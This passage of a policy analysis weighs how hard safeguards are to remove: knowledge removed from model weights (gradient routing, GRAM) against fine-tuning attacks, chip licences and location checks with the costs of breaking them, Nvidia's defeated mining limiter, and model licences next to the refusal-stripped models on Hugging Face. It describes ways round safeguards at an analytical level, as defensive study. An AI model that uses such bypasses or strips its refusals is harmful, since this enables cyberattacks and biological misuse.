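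When some labels were missing, the order changed, and gradient routing removed more than filtering did. A filter lets unlabelled forest stories through, and the model learns from them like any others. With gradient routing, the part of the network that has already specialised in forest stories also helps predict the unlabelled ones, so the prediction errors are smaller and the rest of the network learns less from them. The researchers call this effect absorption.

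The removal was less precise in a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the part meant for virology damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than its predictions of hazardous biology papers, and the researchers had to repair it with a little ordinary training. They then trained the repaired model on two of the hazardous papers. Afterwards, its loss was still 0.18 higher than the original model's on other papers of this kind, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary text. This shows that the removal was fairly selective, but training on two documents is a very weak attack.

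### An asymmetry ratio near 1

*Beyond Data Filtering* improved the method and tested it against a longer attack. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and set aside a small part of each layer for biology. After they deleted this part, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost performance. The attacker needed the same amount when a strict filter had removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology. The attacker needed 85 million tokens when the filter had removed only biology, and 13 million after RMU.

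The method made training on other subjects 5% to 6% less efficient, which allows a rough calculation of the asymmetry ratio. The attack mixed the biology text with an equal amount of other text, so it used about 184 million tokens in all.

attack: 184 million / 3.7 billion ≈ 5% of pretraining

added training: 5% to 6% of pretraining

ratio ≈ 0.8 to 1

This ratio is far above the 0.005 for DETER, but it doesn't mean that the model was safe. At $3.30 per exaFLOP, the attack would cost about 90 cents. The ratio is high partly because the attacker had to restore the model's knowledge of a whole science. Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, or about 137 million tokens, and the attack used two thirds as much. Restoring a narrower subject would probably take less. Since the strict filter lasted just as long without slowing training, the main advantages of gradient routing are the second model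 it provides and its tolerance of missing labels.

That tolerance was considerable in a separate test, in which the researchers tried to confine Spanish to one part of a bilingual model but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from just under a million tokens. The leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

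### Several restricted models from one run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The layer's output is

*h*_out = *E*_core(*h*_in) + Σ *m*_i · *E*_i(*h*_in)

Here *h*_in is the layer's input, *E*_core is the shared core, and *E*_i is the module for subject *i*. The provider sets the switch *m*_i to 1 to turn the module on and 0 to turn it off. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The four switches give 16 combinations, and turning on several modules together did not reduce performance.

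During training, a virology text always updates the virology module, but it updates the core only some of the time, with an adjustable probability. In tests on a small model, a higher probability improved the model's general ability but also put more knowledge of the restricted subjects into the core. At the highest setting, a short attack restored nearly all of the restricted knowledge.

The researchers express performance as a compute ratio. A score of 0.77 means the model predicts a type of text as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training. The table shows results for removing topics such as alien encounters from a small model trained on children's stories. Scores on the removed topics start high because stories about them have a lot in common with the other stories.

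| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was about as hard to undo as filtering, and the attack reversed nearly all of the unlearning. The pattern was the same for the larger model with the realistic subjects. With half the labels missing, GRAM again removed more than filtering did, scoring 0.60 on the restricted subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering.

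However, the attacks were light. For each realistic subject, the attacker had about 0.5 million tokens and could train on them up to 200 times, which would cost less than $2 for the 800-million-weight model. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect more data or computing to restore part of the capability, as with filtering.

They also found that removal lasted better in larger models, up to 5 billion weights, but the attacker's data stayed the same size while the training data grew about 100-fold. The attacker's 0.5 million tokens amounted to about 22% of the smallest model's training text on each restricted subject, but 0.2% of the largest model's. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how much data a determined attacker would need.

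GRAM took a fifth of the training compute that filtering did in this experiment because the researchers wanted five versions of the model, one with no modules and one for each subject. A developer who needs only the restricted version would save no compute by using GRAM. The researchers also don't know whether later training, such as RLHF, would weaken the separation between the core and the modules.

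GRAM gives no protection from the provider or from a thief who takes the whole model, because either could restore the missing capability by turning the module back on. A developer could publish the core and keep the modules on its own servers, but it would have to guard them closely, because someone who already had the core would need to steal only a small file. Each module in the 800-million-weight model has 49 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

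### Waiting for an open-weight model

Many people who want a restricted capability can wait for an open-weight model that has it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months for slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests and their recent ranges overlap, so it isn't clear whether the lag is still shrinking.

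Someone who waits for open-weight models to catch up may also have no refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The model was a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

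Its successor, GLM-5.3, gives an idea of what the bypass costs. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that limiting powerful hacking abilities to trusted users is no longer possible. This is probably right for abilities that closed models had half a year ago, but it goes too far for the newest abilities. A six-month lead gives software companies time to use a closed model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers have an equally good open one. How much this helps depends on how quickly the fixes reach users.

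## Controls built into chips

A provider's safeguards on its own servers stop applying when someone runs the weights elsewhere. A control built into the chips could still apply, because a large model needs many specialised chips wherever it runs. A chip's owner can tamper with it in private, just as someone can with downloaded weights. But nobody can copy a chip, so if removing a control takes physical work on each one, the total work grows with the number of chips, even if someone posts instructions online. Few of the strong designs exist outside research papers so far.

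### Performance caps

The simplest control makes a chip slower at a particular task. A manufacturer can do this by leaving circuits out or permanently disconnecting them before sale. No key can unlock the lost speed, and restoring it would take physical work on each chip, if it is possible at all.

The manufacturer can instead set the limit in firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip. To protect the firmware, the manufacturer digitally signs each version with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key before running it. Removing the limit therefore requires the secret key or a flaw in the firmware or the signature check.

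In late 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of its A100 AI chip for the Chinese market. It exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which kept it under a US export limit. Buyers could work around a speed cap like this without removing it. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a similarly limited chip, using software it had written to make good use of the slower links.

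A stricter version is the fixed set, a group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with anything outside the group. RAND researchers examined the idea in 2024. A buyer could run a model on one set but would struggle to train a very large model across hundreds of them. *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets among the ways to make exported chips less useful for prohibited training.

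### Licences that run out

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed giving AI chips operating licences, similar to the product keys that unlock commercial software. A security module on the chip would check for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew periodically. They would not renew it if the owner acquired the chip in violation of export rules or refused a legally required inspection. CNAS would apply these licences mainly to data-centre chips, and notes that some companies already use hardware licences of this kind.

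A licence can be a small signed file that names one chip and an expiry date, so the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. With 90-day licences, a smuggled chip would work for at most 90 days, and nobody would have to find it to stop it. This is a big advantage over a control that only reports a problem.

To keep an unlicensed chip running, an attacker has to obtain the signing key, find a flaw in the check or physically disable the module. How hard that is depends mostly on where the check takes place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes licences added to existing chips through a firmware update as very unlikely to be secure against governments. Security cameras might help by recording tampering, but someone would need access to the building to install them.

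*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design for future chips. Its researchers had earlier proposed a firmware version as the quickest option, but worried that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it through a single component. The new design puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip, and each block checks separately for a current licence. If disabling one block cost a hypothetical $10, an attacker who had to disable 4,000 would spend $40,000 to unlock one chip. However, the blocks would all share a design and accept the same signatures, so a shared flaw or a stolen signing key could still defeat them all at once.

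### Location from signal delay

A location check is meant to reveal that a chip has moved to a forbidden country. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds,

distance ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

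If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, or at least 17 milliseconds even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner than the distance allows.

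Real networks add their own delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites, at third hand, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres but usually good enough to tell countries apart.

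The weak point in checking a chip's location by how quickly it responds is the chip's secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have a device in Singapore respond as if it were the chip, while the real chip was elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that these delay-based checks may work without new hardware, but that it is unclear whether current chips protect their keys against physical attack. If every chip has a different key, an attacker has to repeat the extraction for each one, unless a software flaw exposes all the keys.

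The same study considers chips that locate themselves using signals from mobile-phone masts or satellites. Both methods would need an antenna on the chip. The study estimates that the mast version is two to four years away and could be difficult to make robust.

Location checks only produce information. If a smuggled chip stops responding to them, the manufacturer knows something is wrong, but the chip keeps working unless the check is tied to a licence.

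### Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

The other designs all depend on the checking circuits being hard for an attacker to reach. Engineers can protect these circuits with an enclosure that is visibly damaged if someone opens it. The enclosure needs no secret key, but someone has to inspect it, so it works well in data centres that inspectors visit and is nearly useless once a chip has gone missing.

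A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect an attempt to open it, and the device then erases its keys or disables itself, without relying on inspectors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed adding to AI chips a mechanism that could support international agreements. The shorter *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets a very demanding goal: nobody should be able to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering, without making the device "permanently inoperable". The memo also calls for a general-purpose processor to do the checking, so that the rules can change without new hardware. This flexibility would be useful in a treaty, but whoever can change the rules could also loosen them.

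Current chips are far from meeting these design goals. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), checks on the chip could give inspectors the clearest view of what it is computing, but they face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". Most high-performance chips appear to lack standard protections, such as dedicated security hardware and pre-release testing by leading outside experts who try to break the design.

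### One break or ten thousand

For a group with *N* chips,

removal cost = *F* + *N* × *v*

where *F* is the one-time cost of finding a way to break the control and *v* is the cost of applying it to each chip. A flaw in firmware may be expensive to find, but applying it takes little more than running a program. A physical break may be cheaper to develop and still need a skilled technician and special equipment for every chip. The table compares the two using invented figures.

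| | Software break | Physical break |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost, *F* | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost per chip, *v* | $1 | $3,000 |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $2,010,000 | $30,500,000 |
| Average per chip | $201 | $3,050 |
| Total for the next group with 10,000 chips, if the method is public | $10,000 | $30,000,000 |

In this example, the physical break is cheaper than the software break for fewer than about 500 chips. At 10,000 chips it costs 15 times as much, or 3,000 times as much once both methods are public. A physical break therefore can't spread for free the way an altered open-weight model can.

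Even so, a large buyer might be willing to pay $30.5 million to remove the control. If a chip costs $30,000, the whole group costs $300 million, so removal adds only about 10%.

The picture changes if tampering often destroys the chip. Let *w* be the cost of one attempt, *P* the price of a chip and *q* the share of attempts that ruin it. Then the cost per unlocked chip is

*v* = (*w* + *q* × *P*) / (1 − *q*)

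With *w* at $3,000 and half of all attempts failing, *v* is $36,000, more than the price of the chip. With a failure rate of 5%, *v* is about $4,700. A tamper-responding enclosure could therefore be worth its cost even if experts can sometimes defeat it.

The manufacturer can also raise *F* by fixing flaws, which forces attackers to find new ones. But the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install the fix. A licence system could require the update for renewal, but this works only if the attacker can't already run the chip without a licence. A flaw in the permanent circuits is much worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that correcting one could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

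### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards unattractive to cryptocurrency miners. Miners were buying large numbers of graphics cards to earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and gamers could hardly find any. In February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, which recognised the calculations used in Ethereum mining and cut its mining speed by about half, while games ran normally. Nvidia said that nobody would be able to remove the limit because the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card), the firmware and the chip authenticated one another.

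The limiter first failed within about three weeks because of a mistake by Nvidia. The company published a test version of its driver containing internal code that switched off the limiter in some set-ups. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. For those users, *F* was zero and *v* was the time it took to download the driver.

Nvidia extended its mining limiter to new versions of several other cards in May 2021. By August, mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed on the limited cards by evading the limiter's detection of mining. Intruders who stole data from Nvidia in February 2022 demanded that the company remove the limiter. In May 2022, just over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, a mining program restored essentially full speed. The limiter lost most of its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

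The limiter slowed many miners for months, which has some value in a safeguard against a temporary shortage. But it couldn't keep up with outsiders who earned money from every improvement. The later breaks were also software, so thousands of owners could use them at almost no extra cost per card.

### How far the mining case carries over

An AI control that has to recognise a forbidden calculation would probably be harder to make work than the mining limiter. Ethereum mining was one fixed algorithm, whereas training a dangerous model uses much the same arithmetic as training a harmless one. Developers also change their software constantly. A firmware cap on large training runs could easily slow legitimate work or miss runs that someone had split up or disguised.

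A government that wants 100,000 advanced chips can also spend far more on finding a flaw than the developers of mining software could. It doesn't need to publish what it finds, so the manufacturer might not learn for years that the control had been broken.

AI chips are easier to control than the mining cards in other ways. The mining cards went to huge numbers of anonymous owners, while most advanced AI chips are in data centres whose operators need repairs, updates and the next generation of chips. A manufacturer can provide these only to operators who comply. Licences and location checks also don't depend on working out what the chip is calculating. The mining-card case is therefore strong evidence against controls that exist mainly in drivers and firmware, but little evidence about a security module designed into the silicon from the start. Nobody has publicly tested such a module on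 a leading AI chip against attackers with this much to gain.

### The Chip Security Act

The debate in Washington is mostly about chips' location. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect the diversion of advanced chips after export. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism would have to be feasible with techniques available when the law takes effect, so the department could not wait for a new type of chip.

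Under this wording, the department could choose very different mechanisms, such as location checks based on signal delay, or periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that operators could move incriminating equipment before an expected visit, and wants inspections at random or very short notice. That criticism seems right. A predictable audit would be easy to evade, and it wouldn't put any control on the chip that someone would have to remove.

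Industry accounts conflict on whether stricter checks are possible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement the tracking measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Even if chips can report their location, a government might be able to defeat the tracking.

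The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, neither of which would make a diverted chip stop working.

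### Nvidia's location software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

The software estimates location from data about the servers and from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It can also check a chip's identity using a signed report from the chip. Voltgrid News reports, again at third hand, that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support signed reports, and that Nvidia acknowledges a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

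Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool is easy to install in an existing data centre. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as free and open source. An operator who no longer cares about Nvidia's approval could remove the safeguard just as easily, by no longer running the tool, but would lose its relationship with its supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The threat of losing that relationship could deter a company that wants more chips every year far more than any technical barrier would, but it does almost nothing to deter a smuggler who has already taken delivery.

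In its announcement, Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain what would happen to companies that decline. It also didn't give the total number of chips in use, so the share that the tool covers is unknown.

### Smuggling and renting as bypasses

Buying chips that have no control, or moving them before anyone checks, may cost less than breaking a control. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that the company had complied with export controls. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) describes his defence as a claim that Nvidia didn't know.

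There is no reliable public count of smuggled chips, but some alleged schemes are very large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. If we assume servers cost $40,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 60,000 chips. These are allegations, and the figure may include other goods. But smuggling anywhere near this scale would be a serious way around any control that covers only some chips.

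The price of smuggled chips also limits how much a strong control can achieve. Suppose a smuggler charges $10,000 extra for a chip without any control. For a buyer of 10,000 chips, the choices are

software break: $201 per chip

physical break: $3,050 per chip

smuggled chip without a control: $10,000 per chip

If engineers made it impossible to break the controls through software and raised the cost of breaking them physically to $36,000, the cheapest way around them would rise only from $201 to $10,000. Raising that cost further would require making smuggling more expensive or waiting until the uncontrolled chips are obsolete.

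Chinese developers can also rent chips that never leave a permitted country. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would correctly show that such a chip was in Malaysia, but not who was using it. New US rules on remote access address this with export licences and obligations on companies, since the chip can't identify its user.

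### Years of design, and chips already sold

According to *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, delay-based location checks should need little preparation because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. Other controls may take years of research to secure, so the paper recommends introducing the requirements in stages. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) urged the US government to fund this research and to exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. The exemption would give manufacturers a commercial reason to install controls that their customers may not want.

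While secure controls are being designed, manufacturers keep selling chips without them. If the total stock of AI chips doubles every year and the design takes three years, there will be eight times as many uncontrolled chips as today when the first controlled chip goes on sale. Even if every chip sold after that has the control, uncontrolled chips will still make up half of the stock a year later and an eighth after three years, ignoring those that break. Their share of useful computing should fall faster than their number, because older chips use more electricity for the same work. But for several years, there would still be many uncontrolled chips for a determined buyer to look for.

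A manufacturer could add a control to older chips by releasing new firmware. Owners who depend on the manufacturer's support might install it, but owners of smuggled chips could keep the old version.

The design work is expensive, but the manufacturer can spread it over all the chips it sells. As an invented case, suppose a control costs $50 million to design and $20 per chip to build, and the manufacturer sells a million chips. Installation then costs $70 million. Using the earlier figures for the two kinds of break, the asymmetry ratios are

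| Chips unlocked | Software break | Physical break |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 43 |

A physical control can have a ratio far above 1 across the whole stock of chips, which almost no safeguard in a model's weights has achieved. But a single buyer only has to unlock its own chips, and for that buyer the ratio is still below 1. The control would therefore be much better at preventing widespread evasion than at stopping one rich and determined group.

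### Objections

Attackers could exploit a control that can stop a chip. If criminals or a hostile government obtained the key used to sign licences or found a way to block renewals, they might shut down hospitals, banks and research centres along with AI companies. Designers can reduce this danger by giving licences a long grace period or by storing several months of licences in advance, but both changes also give a smuggler more time. With 90 days of reserve licences on top of a 90-day licence, a stolen chip could run for almost six months.

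Another option is to give up the power to stop chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that licensing could let an inspector see what is happening without being able to veto it. This removes much of the danger of a mass shutdown, but smuggled chips would keep running.

Foreign customers may not want chips that another country can track or disable. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches or back doors, and argued against adding them. If controls push buyers towards competitors whose chips have none, the controls will cover a smaller share of the world's computing.

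Sputnik's report also describes a letter to Congress in which three companies that develop location technology argued the opposite. They expect reliable verification to speed up export approvals and increase sales. Their forecast should be treated with some caution because they would profit from the requirement, but at least one seller partly agrees. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia chips in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval. He also worried that the wider set of new rules would delay honest customers. Buyers will probably accept tracking if they can't get the chips otherwise, but those with a good alternative may switch to it.

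*Trusted Chips*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, is more broadly sceptical. It finds no clear definition of a trusted chip and warns that the discussion could distract from the underlying policy problems. The warning is fair for location checks in particular, which are of little use if nobody investigates a missing chip.

**Abuse by the key holder.** A government with the power to refuse licences could use it in a trade dispute or against a company it dislikes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several parties to approve a licence. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, then

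parties needed to license a chip = *k*

parties needed to block it = *n* − *k* + 1

If a chip needs approval from *k* of five parties to keep running, setting *k* at 5 lets any one party shut it down by refusing. With *k* at 2, a shutdown takes four parties, but any two can license a smuggled fleet. With *k* at 3, each kind of abuse takes three parties. No choice of *k* makes both difficult, so the parties would need to be independent enough that three of them are unlikely to collude.

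Most controls that a company could introduce soon would have one key holder, the manufacturer. The manufacturer could lift a firmware cap or a licence requirement from every connected chip with one signed update, so for the manufacturer both *F* and *v* are close to zero.

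## Licences, company promises and laws

Someone can break a licence or a law without altering the model or the chip, so the main deterrent is the risk of getting caught. The people who made the rule can also withdraw it, which may take a day or several years.

### What model licences forbid

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released need separate permission. The contract includes a list of forbidden uses that applies to everyone. If a user breaches any term, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Anyone who passes on the model must include a copy of the licence.

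Meta forbids military use of Llama 4, a later generation, and the removal of its safety measures. Stripping the model's refusals is therefore a breach of contract, though it costs just a few dollars.

Many smaller projects use Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which permit wide use of a model but ban a list of harmful purposes. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that generates these licences. Each licence contains ten compulsory clauses, and the developer can choose from fifteen more. People used the site to create 308 licences in about 14 months. Clauses against deception, law-breaking and malware were the most popular, and those about death or injury were among the least popular.

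Writing a restriction takes minutes with such a tool, but most developers don't add one. Of the roughly 650,000 licensed models on the hosting site Hugging Face, McDuff and colleagues found that 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. An earlier study found that the share with restrictions rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. The share may have fallen since then, although the two counts may not be comparable.

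*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to a use policy, and 61.4% had a permissive licence, which sets almost no conditions. Someone who dislikes Meta's terms can therefore avoid them by downloading another model.

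### Are the licences enforceable?

Software licences are usually enforceable because of copyright. The owner allows copying on certain conditions, and a user who breaks them may be infringing the copyright. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. US copyright protects what a human author has created, but a training algorithm sets the billions of weights, and the developer controls little more than the data and the method. Even if a court found enough human authorship, it might regard the weights as a functional procedure, which copyright doesn't cover. Chae and colleagues also think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but no precedent has settled the question.

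Developers could instead rely on contract law, which doesn't require copyright but binds only the people who agreed to the contract. Meta claims that Llama's terms bind anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, unless users had proper notice of them. Someone who downloads an altered copy from a stranger may never have seen Meta's terms. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that ban copying allowed under copyright law.

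A use policy is even weaker when the model also has a permissive licence. The Apache 2.0 licence, which 223 of the 500 models use, grants broad rights and doesn't restrict what the model is used for. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides any use policy the developer publishes alongside it. Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the list, have permissive licences and a usage policy that the models' own documentation doesn't mention. The rights under Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, so a developer can't add restrictions to the same release later, although a developer who starts with restrictions can drop them at any time.

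By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, and there seems to have been no such lawsuit since. Developers have had good opportunities to sue. For example, the licences for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, forbid harassment, but many people have used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Meta did send takedown notices against unofficial copies of the first Llama model in 2023, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite the licence's ban on military use.

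For someone who ignores a licence,

expected cost of a breach = chance of enforcement × penalty

Suppose one violator in 10,000 loses a lawsuit and has to pay $150,000, the most a US court can normally award for wilfully infringing a single copyright without proof of loss. The expected cost to each violator is $15. If copyright doesn't apply, the developer has to prove how much money it lost from the breach of contract, which is hard for a model it gives away. The expected cost could then be close to zero, especially for a user who is anonymous or in another country.

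A large company faces very different odds of being penalised for breaking a licence. It has money to lose, and the Llama licence requires it to display "Built with Llama" on products that contain the model. If it had a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million in damages and business, the expected loss would be $1 million. Licences therefore probably influence companies with lawyers much more than they influence people who intend serious harm.

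McDuff and colleagues want better tools for detecting breaches, such as hidden marks in a model's outputs. These tools could make enforcement more likely, but they would not settle the doubts about copyright and would reveal little about what someone does in private.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban specific harmful uses. They worry that broad private terms discourage honest research and competition. A public authority can also act without relying on the developer's licence. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

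California law makes some licence terms compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers to include a hidden label in AI-generated content and to require anyone who licenses their system to keep the label working. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the label must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because this duty comes from a statute, it should be easier to enforce than an ordinary use policy, though it still depends on the provider finding out that the label was disabled.

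### The stripped models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face can enforce rules that developers don't, because so many people get open-weight models there. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still available in November.

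Other counts are of similar size. In May 2026, the American public radio station WYSU carried a report of over 6,000 models altered with one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* analysed 8,608 collections of model files with modified safeguards. The counts use different definitions, so they don't show how fast the total has grown in 2026. They may also include several copies of the same model in different formats, and a count based on tags misses untagged models.

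Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. This does not necessarily forbid every model without refusals. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". Many users want that, but the same change also helps attackers. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request.

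In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models that the same uploader described as unrestricted stayed on the site, including another altered GLM-5.3. Other people's models advertised for cyberattacks also remained. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one model.

Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven in other areas too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden. In one case, a Hugging Face co-founder said that making models for political purposes violated the terms of separate software. This is a rare example of use restrictions having a visible effect, and the host applied them.

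The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises an investigation by AI Forensics. Seven of the nine image-editing tools it tested on Hugging Face produced fake nude images, even though the investigators did not try to get around the tools' safeguards. The findings led to scrutiny by regulators in the EU and Britain.

A host could remove every openly labelled model with much less effort than it takes to train models to resist tampering. Determined criminals could still strip the safeguards themselves or look for another site. But casual users would lose the easiest source, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, sees a clear difference between stripping safeguards privately and distributing the results on a mass scale. Even imperfect moderation could therefore be worthwhile.

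### Companies amending their own promises

Several leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they promise to apply. A company's managers can usually change its framework without anyone else's approval.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. The revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

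A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a company that keeps strict rules while its competitors ignore theirs may lose customers without making the world much safer. But the revision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards just when another company has released something dangerous, which is when people outside OpenAI might most want it to keep them.

A company can also keep a framework without showing that it follows it. Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company can freely release the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

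California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes such promises harder to break quietly. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. They can still weaken the framework, but if they make an important change, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

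### Orders that ended in a day

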